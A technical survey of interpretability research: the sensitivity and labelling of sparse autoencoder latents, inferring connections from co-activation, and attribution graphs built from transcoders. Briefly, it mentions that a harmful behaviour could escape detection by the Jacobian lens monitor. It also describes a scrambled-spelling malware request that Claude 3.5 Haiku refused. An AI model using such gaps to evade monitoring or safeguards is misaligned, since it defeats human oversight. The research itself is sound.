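Templeton and colleagues measured specificity but not sensitivity, because they had no unbiased way to produce text about a concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge latent activated strongly on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson used existing text instead. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant each was to the concept behind each of the four latents. A latent counted as detecting its concept if it activated anywhere in the snippet. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to yield enough data, even in a sample of about 20 million tokens.

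The other three latents, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not activate on most of the relevant snippets. Claude rated a passage about molecules that stop nerve fibres growing through scar tissue 10, but the brain sciences latent did not activate on it. The tourist attractions latent did not activate on a passage about Angkor Wat.

Many other latents in the dictionaries activated on more of the relevant snippets than these three, which ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 10%. In a dictionary of a million latents, even the top 0.1% is a thousand latents. But high sensitivity alone means little, because a latent that activated on everything would score perfectly. The most sensitive latent for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they involved the brain. The best result was a latent for the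 history of tourist attractions, which activated in every snippet rated 9 or 10 for that topic.

Several latents may cover a topic together. For example, when the brain sciences latent did not activate, another latent often activated near the word "brain". Turner and colleagues could not explain every clear instance this way, and they left open the possibility that the dictionaries miss some of the information Sonnet has about these topics.

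Their test can't distinguish a latent that misses its concept from a label that is too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided labels. For each latent, they collected the ten short passages that activate it most strongly and five more sampled with a preference for strong activations. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write ten similar texts, and measured how many of them activated the latent. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

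They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity, but some that were easy to describe did not. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for automatic interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the latent. The failures therefore seem to come from the latents, at least among the easily described ones that the annotators saw.

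Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Absorption may be part of the reason, because it also gets worse as dictionaries grow. But sensitivity also declined in Matryoshka dictionaries, which are designed to prevent absorption.

These averages look much better than the July 2024 results because a miss means something different in each test. Turner and colleagues tested whether a latent responds to a whole topic that a person has named, while Tian and colleagues tested whether it responds to text closely related to its own examples, which are mostly the ones that activate it most strongly. The lighthouse latent could do badly on the broader test and well on the narrower one if its strongest examples all came from, say, travel guides.

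### How the sample of examples changes a label

Automatic labelling makes it affordable to describe every latent. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimate that their method would cost about $200 per million latents. For each latent, a language model generates a short description from 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked. Another model then uses the description to predict which texts activate the latent.

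The description changes with the choice of passages:

- The strongest examples tend to give concise, specific labels that fit those examples but miss the rest of the distribution.
- Random activating examples give labels that cover more varied text, sometimes at the expense of the strongest examples.
- Examples from each tenth of the activations, ordered by strength, can give labels too broad to be informative.

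A label could also score well because the test has the same bias as the labelling. According to Paulo and colleagues, the usual way to score a label mixes the strongest activations with random text, which takes little compute but over-represents the strongest activations. In the example above, "lighthouses" would get a nearly perfect score on such a test, but it would identify only 8% of randomly chosen activations.

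Some latents are hard to label from any selection of inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Short passages also leave out any earlier text that a latent depends on.

Scores for individual latents can change a great deal with the random draw of examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels for roughly 250 latents in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one step of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. This share is 1 if every latent keeps its score, and about 0 if two scores for the same latent are no more alike than scores for different latents.

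For the test in which a model picks out activating passages, rewording the label left reliability at 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models, but drawing new examples reduced it to 0.18 and 0.07. On three of the four kinds of score, the ten best latents from one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random sets of ten from 250 would, which is 0.4 latents on average. A list of "the most interpretable latents" may therefore mostly reflect which examples were drawn.

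The average scores barely showed this. For Pythia, the mean on the passage test stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Van der Ben and colleagues searched only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens (320,000 tokens) in each collection, and a larger search might give steadier results. They also used one scoring model and one layer per network.

### Averages over the latents that remain

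A latent has to activate often enough to get a label. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, in passages of 256 tokens. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, an average of 15% per layer never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, these shares fell to 1% and 15%. Van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples per latent, which excluded 51% of the latents for Apertus-8B.

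When a study filters out some latents, its averages describe only those that remain. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from the million-latent dictionary and kept the 2,061 that activated often enough and still responded to shortened passages. Of these, 1,265 scored at least 0.9 for interpretability and activated on more than half of the new texts. Those 1,265 make up 94% of the easily described latents but about 13% of the original sample.

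Most of the other latents were not tested, so they can't be counted as failures. If the 2,061 have an average sensitivity of 0.86, the average for the whole sample could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.97, depending on the rest. The excluded latents are rarer or depend on longer passages, so there is little reason to expect them to behave like the 2,061. Choosing different training data can also raise automatic scores without adding any concepts to the dictionary. Even an average over all latents would leave out concepts that have no latent.

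### Reading only what the model could say

Labelling favours whatever someone can put into words. A recent method makes this preference part of its definition. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens and apply it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It needs neither a dictionary nor a set of top examples. For each layer, it estimates how a small change to the activation h at token t would change the final layer's vectors at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

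J = average of ∂h_final(t′) ÷ ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

The researchers multiply an activation by J, normalise the result, and apply the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When the researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" scored highest at several layers.

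Each vocabulary token has its own direction at each layer. About 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance of the activations. Only a small fraction of SAE latents point in directions similar to these, and the rest mainly track syntax and other low-level information.

A small part of a concept's representation has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split concept representations into a part built from 16 token directions, which typically held 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced one part of that sport's representation with the same part from another sport's. Swapping the token part moved the new answer into the model's top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

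The lens can still miss information that the model is using. In one test, Sonnet read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it only had to predict the word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. It did appear when Sonnet was asked which part of speech came next. According to Anthropic's summary, fluent speech, simple recall and correct grammar mostly do not involve these directions.

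Concepts without a one-token name may not show up clearly, and readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for auditing models but do not claim that monitoring with it is sufficient. They warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it runs automatically, without passing through anything the lens can read.

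## Connections inferred from joint activity

To explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers need to know which latents influence which others, as well as what each one represents. One approach that takes little computation is to infer these connections from recordings by finding latents whose activations vary together. Neuroscientists have long tried this with brain cells and have found that it often leads them to infer connections that do not exist.

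### Active together, predictive or causal

Suppose one latent responds to lists of ingredients and another, in a later layer, responds to cooking instructions. A link between them could mean any of three things:

- They are active together. Both tend to be active in the same texts, perhaps only because recipes contain ingredients and instructions.
- One predicts the other. Knowing the ingredient latent's activation improves a prediction of the instruction latent's activation, even if the prediction already uses the other recorded latents.
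- One affects the other. If a researcher changes the ingredient latent and leaves the rest of its layer alone, the instruction latent changes.

Neuroscience has roughly parallel terms. *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data* (Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya, 2017) defines functional connectivity as statistical dependence between recordings, effective connectivity as direct influence, and anatomical connectivity as the existence of synapses. But researchers usually estimate effective connectivity by fitting a model to recordings, so the evidence for influence is often only that one neuron's activity helps predict another's. Inference from recordings can also miss a synapse, for example if the sending neuron was inactive throughout.

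### A missing common cause

A short calculation shows how a false connection arises. Let z be the strength of some feature, and let two units depend on it:

x = 2z + u and y = 2z + v

Here u and v stand for everything else that affects each unit. The variables z, u and v are independent, each with variance 1. Changing x would not affect y, but x and y each have variance 4 + 1 = 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

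A researcher who has recorded z can control for it by subtracting the parts of x and y that z predicts, then correlating the remainders. Those remainders are u and v, so the correlation falls to zero.

Now suppose she has only an estimate ẑ that captures 80% of z's variance. Then z = ẑ + e, where e has variance 0.2 and is uncorrelated with ẑ. After she controls for ẑ, 2e + u and 2e + v remain. Their covariance is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and each has variance 1.8, so their correlation is 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.44. If the estimate captures a share s of z's variance, the remaining correlation is

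4(1 − s) ÷ (4(1 − s) + 1)

| Share of z captured | Correlation left between x and y |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.17 |
| 99% | 0.04 |

Incomplete coverage therefore produces false connections, and more data only makes them look more certain. The sampling error of a correlation is about 1/√n for n independent tokens, or 0.001 for a million, so even the 0.04 in the last row would look highly significant. We cannot infer s for a particular feature from a dictionary's overall score.

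Controlling for more units can also create false connections. Suppose x and y are independent and both feed into a third unit, c = x + y + w, where x, y and w all have variance 1. When c is fixed, a larger x tends to go with a smaller y, so controlling for c gives x and y a correlation of −0.5. A researcher should control for common causes but not common effects, so she needs to know which units are which.

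### Hidden neurons

Neuroscientists call the missing-cause error the common-input problem, because unrecorded neurons may drive several of the recorded ones. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues demonstrated it in a simulated network of 50 neurons in *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (2013). Sixteen of the neurons had no connections to one another but shared many inputs from the rest. The simulation ran for 5 million time steps, so a shortage of data could not explain any errors.

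When they recorded only those 16 neurons throughout, their method inferred many connections among them that did not exist. When they recorded a random 16 of the 50 at each step, it estimated the whole network well, including the absence of connections among the original 16. They got this result even though they recorded each neuron only about a third of the time and each pair together about a tenth of the time.

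Recording random subsets of neurons works because the method needs only the average covariance between each pair of neurons, at the same time step and one step apart. If the researcher records every pair often enough, she can fill in the table of covariances and use it to discount shared inputs. Scanning the network in adjacent blocks does not work, because some pairs are never recorded together.

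Inferring connections takes much longer when only some of the neurons are recorded at each step. Soudry and colleagues found that the recording time has to grow roughly in proportion to N ÷ p², where N is the number of neurons and p is the share recorded at a time. Recording 10% of the neurons at a time therefore takes about 100 times as long as recording them all. If some neurons are never recorded, the bias they cause may remain however long the experiment lasts.

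Huang (2015), in *Effects of hidden nodes on network structure inference*, examined how the size of the error depends on the hidden nodes in networks of two-state nodes. In the simplest case, two observed nodes are not linked to each other, but both are linked to the same hidden node with strength J. If the hidden node favours neither state, Huang's formulas give a false link of 0.22 when J is 0.5 and 0.87 when J is 1, so a strong common cause produces a false link almost as strong as the real ones.

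In simulated networks of 100 nodes with about ten links each, the error in the inferred connections grew as Huang hid more nodes and shrank when the hidden nodes were strongly biased towards one state. A node that hardly varies can't make other nodes vary together, so the same hidden node might produce false links on one set of inputs and none on another.

In *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research* (2018), Mehler and Kording argue that confounding is too severe for most brain recordings to support causal claims. They define x as affecting y if perturbing x would change y. Researchers record so few of a brain's neurons that the unobserved ones probably have more influence than the observed ones, and many causal structures could produce the same correlations. Statistical adjustment works only if researchers have measured the right variables, which is unlikely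 when most of the brain is unrecorded.

The experiment itself can be a common cause of joint activity. Cole, Ito and colleagues (2018) report in *Task activations produce spurious but systematic inflation of task functional connectivity estimates* that brain regions can look more connected during a task because they each respond to its timing. Similarly, two latents in a language model can look connected because they both respond to the prompt.

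Brain regions can look connected even after surgeons have separated them. Discover's *functional connectivity between surgically disconnected brain regions* describes a study of five epilepsy patients who had one temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe, surgically disconnected. In each patient, the disconnected region's activity still correlated with activity in other areas. The correlations were weak and involved different areas in different patients, so some may be noise.

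### False connections when nothing is hidden

Mehler and Kording accept that inference should work if researchers record every neuron, the neurons are noisy, and their transfer functions (the rules that turn a neuron's inputs into its output) are known. Knowing the transfer functions matters even when no neuron is hidden. Suppose x = z² + u and y = z² + v, where z, u and v are independent standard normal variables. A researcher records z perfectly but controls for it with a linear model. Because z² is uncorrelated with z, the correlation between x and y stays at 2/3.

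In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (2020), Das and Fiete found that sophisticated methods infer false connections even with unlimited data from every cell. They arranged simulated neurons in a ring, gave each one the same pattern of connections, and varied only the overall strength of those connections (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, 2020). When the connections were strong, the network's activity patterns made unconnected neurons highly correlated, and a wide range of methods inferred links between them.

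Das and Fiete attribute the error to a mismatch between the network's true dynamics and the model used for inference. They consider this mismatch inevitable with real data, but suggest that a simple input that suppresses activity and pushes the circuit far from its usual state might reduce the bias. With enough such data, they write, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity.

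A more flexible model can also help. In *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, Yoon (2025) simulated eight minutes of activity in a ring of 100 neurons and recorded all of them. A generalised linear model, which predicts each neuron's firing from a weighted sum of recent activity, predicted firing much better than a constant rate would. However, it inferred links between unconnected neurons, and the normalised error of its connections was 0.244. A graph neural network, which can learn more complicated dynamics, reduced the error to 0.061. Part of this improvement may be because the network assumes that connections are symmetric, which is true of this ring.

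### What changes when the weights are known

An artificial network meets two of Mehler and Kording's three conditions, since researchers can record every unit and know how each one computes its value. It lacks the third, noisy units, because every run on a given input normally produces the same activations. All the variation in a recording therefore comes from the choice of inputs. If two units a and b have equal values on every sampled text, then y = 2a, y = 2b and y = a + b fit the recording equally well. Only a text on which a and b differ, or a direct change to one of them, could show whether y depends on a, b or both.

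Researchers don't need to infer connections between neurons from activity, because they can see from the weights which neurons feed into which. They also know the direction of influence, which in current language models runs from earlier layers and tokens to later ones. This makes it easier to avoid controlling for a common effect.

Much of the problem returns with latents, because no weight in the model connects one latent to another. A researcher can calculate the strength of a direct path between two latents from their directions and the model's weights. But the layers in between are nonlinear, so the actual influence changes with the input.

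The later latent can also depend on the unexplained remainder of the activation, which is often substantial. If that remainder contains the feature z, two latents that depend on z will look connected, just as x and y did.

The researcher has recorded the remainder too, so she can control for the whole activation vector, but doing so can't show whether the earlier latent matters. The encoder computes the latent from that vector, so fixing the vector also fixes the latent. If she controls for less, common causes may remain. To separate a latent's effect from the effects of everything it normally occurs with, she has to change the latent during a run.

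Pooling dictionaries trained from different seeds is loosely equivalent to the neuroscientists' remedy of recording changing subsets of neurons, and it might bring in some of the missing common causes. A feature that no dictionary contains would still cause bias, like a neuron that is never recorded.

### Networks of co-active latents

Studies that build networks from latents differ in what they claim the links mean. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) links latents that often occur in the same sentence, paragraph, subchapter or chapter of a textbook. It counts a latent as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold. The paper describes this as answering "a corpus question" about what a latent tends to appear with. The links therefore describe the textbook as the dictionary represents it, and need not match any computation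 in the model.

The size of the text unit strongly affects how often latents occur together. If two unrelated latents are each present in a random 5% of sentences, they occur together in 0.25% of sentences, about 16% of ten-sentence paragraphs and practically every 200-sentence chapter. A graph built from co-occurrence within chapters would link them unless it corrected for chance.

The mix of topics in a sample also affects how often latents are active together. Suppose two latents respond only to chemistry, which makes up 10% of a sample, and each is active on a random 10% of the chemistry tokens. Across the whole sample they are active together ten times as often as they would be if they were independent, although they are independent within the chemistry text. "Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features" removes latents irrelevant to the domain before building its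 graphs, but the topics of individual chapters can still be common causes of joint activity.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) combines co-activation with a causal test. It links non-dense latents in adjacent layers if their activations have a correlation above 0.9, then removes connected groups from the model to see how the output changes. Only a few of the groups had significant causal effects.

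The removals are evidence that those few groups affect the output, but they do not show that the latents within a group affect one another. Even a correlation above 0.9 can come from a common cause. In the earlier example, x and y would correlate that strongly if z's coefficient were slightly more than 3 instead of 2. In the residual stream, a link between latents in adjacent layers may also mean only that both represent the same feature, which the model carried forward unchanged.

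Co-activation can also be a poor guide to meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) measures the similarity of inputs by the overlap between their sets of active latents. The results resembled human conceptual structure, but less closely than ordinary cosine similarity did. Controlled changes to a text's meaning also produced mismatched changes in its set of active latents. Absorption is one possible cause, because a co-activation network would then have no link between the "short" and "starts with S" latents, even though the model represents both properties at once.

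Other studies use prediction to draw directed links. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) fits each component's activation as a weighted sum of a few others and draws an arrow wherever a weight is not zero. The paper calls the result a surrogate for the model's nonlinear computation and puts unmodeled contributions into the error term. If an unmodeled factor affects two components, the regression can give a nonzero weight between them even when neither affects the other. In the example with 80% of z captured, predicting y from x and ẑ gives x a weight of 0.44, although x has no effect on y.

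*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) uses the DAGMA algorithm to learn a directed graph without cycles from the activations of sparse concept latents. The graph is meant to show how concepts depend on one another across several steps of reasoning. Fitting such a graph does not solve the problem of missing latents. If z has no latent, a graph of x and y alone needs an arrow between them to account for their correlation of 0.8. An arrow in either direction would be wrong, and if the variables are normally distributed, both directions fit the data equally well.

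## Connections traced through a replacement model and tested by intervention

Researchers can also calculate connections from a model's weights, which avoids mistaking the effect of a common cause for one latent's influence on another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deal with the nonlinear layers between latents by replacing the model's neurons with a sparse dictionary and tracing connections through the replacement. They then change latents in the original model to check whether it responds as the traced connections predict.

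### The replacement model

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the neurons and process each token separately. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input rather than rebuilding the vector it receives, so its latents stand in for the layer's neurons. Predicting the output from the input seems to be harder than rebuilding the output. Shi and colleagues note that Gemma Scope's transcoders did worse than its MLP-output SAEs across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

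Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a(ℓ) lists the latent activations at layer ℓ, the predicted MLP output at that layer is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each W holds the directions that one layer's latents write to another layer. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on the latents' activity.

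The largest transcoder trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, used an average of 88 per token, and had a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million latents, used an average of 235 per token, and had a normalised error of 21.7%.

The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output, and its errors build up from layer to layer. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Every test prompt was one that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the test excludes the original's easiest predictions and all of its mistakes.

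A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. For every token and layer, they add an error node equal to the difference between the MLP's actual output and the replacement's prediction of it. They also fix the attention patterns, and the numbers by which normalisation steps divide each vector, at their values from the original run.

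The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on the prompt it was built for. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses. Even if the transcoder always predicted zero, the match would be exact, with the error nodes supplying the whole MLP output.

### Building an attribution graph

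The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that decide whether each latent activates. The contribution of a source latent s to a target latent t is therefore

contribution = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the source's activation and w adds up every path from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. The contributions from all sources add up to the target's score before its threshold.

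*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Suppose, for illustration, that a "Texas" latent receives input from two source latents and an error node. A "Dallas" latent with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5, a "state" latent with activation 2 and weight 0.2 contributes 0.4, and the error node contributes 0.6. The score is 2.5, of which 60% comes from "Dallas", 16% from "state" and 24% from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

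Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every contribution, scale each node's inputs to add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The influence of each node on every other, through paths of any length, is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

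A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group latents with similar roles by hand and draw a simpler diagram. In the diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, which combine with "capital" latents to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

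### Scores for a graph

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores that measure how much of a graph's influence passes through latents instead of error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing through any error node.

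The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors compound along a path. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.8 for a chain of any length. The replacement score is 0.8ᵏ for a chain with k links, which is 0.64 for two links and 0.41 for four.

For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with their cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. For a different prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. With these lengths, the chain formula gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. Much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage may therefore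 come from its shorter paths.

Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may misrepresent the model. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, the separate transcoders produced a path with seven steps of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to latents in layer 1 and hid a pattern in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents repeatedly strengthened each other. If the original model contains this pattern, the cross-layer transcoder's graph describes it less accurately, despite having the higher replacement score.

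Later work reports higher scores for smaller models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. But scores from different papers are hard to compare, because they depend on the model, the prompts and the number of active latents. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the transcoder design with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score of four designs. The paper attributes this to the design having 452 active latents per token, compared with 360 in two of the others, which gave influence more paths through latents.

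A graph can also get a perfect replacement score without any dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons and reports that the score reaches 1.0 when a graph includes all of them. Such a graph resembles the untrained dictionary of raw coordinates, which reconstructs every activation and explains nothing. The scores measure how much influence passes through nodes that someone could try to interpret, but not whether anyone has managed to interpret them.

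Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs provide "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", although they find this hard to quantify precisely. The estimate depends on their own judgement and choice of prompts. The examples they published are the successful ones, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the graph leaves out

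Because attention patterns are kept fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a prompt that mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model selected that token to copy. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

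The graph also omits inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can matter. Haiku has latents that promote declining to answer, and latents for familiar people and facts suppress them. If the model invents an answer about someone it does not know, something may have wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" latents, which would then be missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found such latents by comparing prompts about a known person and an invented one, but this method requires a hypothesis about which prompts to compare.

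Error nodes appear in the graph, but they have no inputs, so researchers cannot trace anything back through them. In one case, a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unusual. Explanations would be particularly useful for unusual prompts, because people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write them.

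Error nodes can matter even when a graph looks informative. Shi and colleagues report that in circuits built from SAE latents and error nodes, removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model. The latents in such a circuit depend on information that the circuit does not explain.

Pruning then removes parts that the graph did explain. For an acronym prompt, a pruning threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. With the removed nodes counted as errors, the completeness scores were 0.87, 0.70 and 0.58. Some methods also limit which latents enter the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces connections from only the 7,500 most influential latents, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

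The remaining latents may be too narrow to describe a mechanism that works across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. A graph for one of these prompts would show a latent that promotes "during", but that latent would not explain the same answer on some of the others.

### Tracing attention

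An attention layer contains several heads, each of which decides how much information to take from earlier tokens. For each pair of tokens, a head calculates a score from the vector q at the token receiving information and the vector k at the token that might supply it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that this score is linear in each vector separately. If SAE latents rebuild q as Σ zᵢdᵢ and k as Σ zⱼdⱼ, the score is

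qᵀWk = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼ(dᵢᵀWdⱼ) + terms for constants and reconstruction errors

where W comes from the head's weights. Each term in the double sum gives the contribution of one pair of latents, so a researcher can list the pairs that most increased the head's attention to a token. With 100 active latents on each side, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head and pair of tokens.

The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. Information can pass between transcoder latents several layers apart through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. SAEs at every layer break the path into single steps. However, connections through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the particular prompt. Kamath and colleagues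 also tried two alternatives, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied "Sally" responded partly to names in general and partly to latents for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle latents on "Sally" only in the attention calculation of selected heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of copying "Sally". For the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" latents on the right option. To test this, the researchers suppressed those latents on the right option and added them to the wrong ones. They say the results support their explanation.

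This is a considerable improvement, because researchers could not answer either question with the original graphs. But the method explains scores for individual tokens, and a head's attention to one token also depends on the scores of the others. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may need to know why it did not attend to the others. That information is available, but the researcher has to search for it by hand. The researcher also has to trace the "correct answer" latents further back to explain how they became active.

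### Checking a graph against the model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers need to intervene on the original model to see whether it works the same way. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" latents, which reduced the activity of the "Texas" latents but hardly affected the latents that promote naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California ones from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

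Interventions sometimes have unexpected effects. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the existence of a last-digit path more than any exact account of how it works.

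Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention will almost automatically confirm a direct edge, because it repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge, with the same fixed attention patterns. Predictions of indirect effects, in which suppressing one latent changes a second and, through it, a third, are a harder test. The researchers also usually changed several latents at once and chose the layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to set latents to negative values instead of zero to change the answer, which suggests that the latents do not account for the whole mechanism.

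A broader test on 20 prompts removed every latent in turn and measured the effect on later ones. The size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. In another test, the researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over later layers. Predictions about nearby effects are therefore much more reliable than predictions about a long chain.

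### Circuits made of neurons

Error nodes exist because a dictionary imitates the MLP layers imperfectly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid them by tracing connections through the neurons themselves. They argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are because researchers used the output of each MLP layer instead of the activations of the neurons inside it. Unlike a coordinate of that output, each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, which makes it a distinct unit of the computation.

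They tested circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, for example choosing "do" or "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the researchers measured how far the logit of the correct verb exceeded that of the wrong one. They selected the neurons that contributed most to this difference, kept them as a circuit, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If m is the mean difference between the logits,

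faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the result when every neuron is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model. To measure completeness, they remove the circuit and keep all the other neurons, then use the same formula. The ideal value is 0, because a complete circuit should leave nothing behind that can do the task. For an attribution graph's completeness score, the ideal is 1.

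Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. The best attribution method also replaces nonlinear steps with linear approximations. With this method, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete, and an equally good circuit of SAE latents needed roughly the same number of latents. They used the approximations only to select neurons and ran the final tests on the original model, so the scores do not depend on a replacement model.

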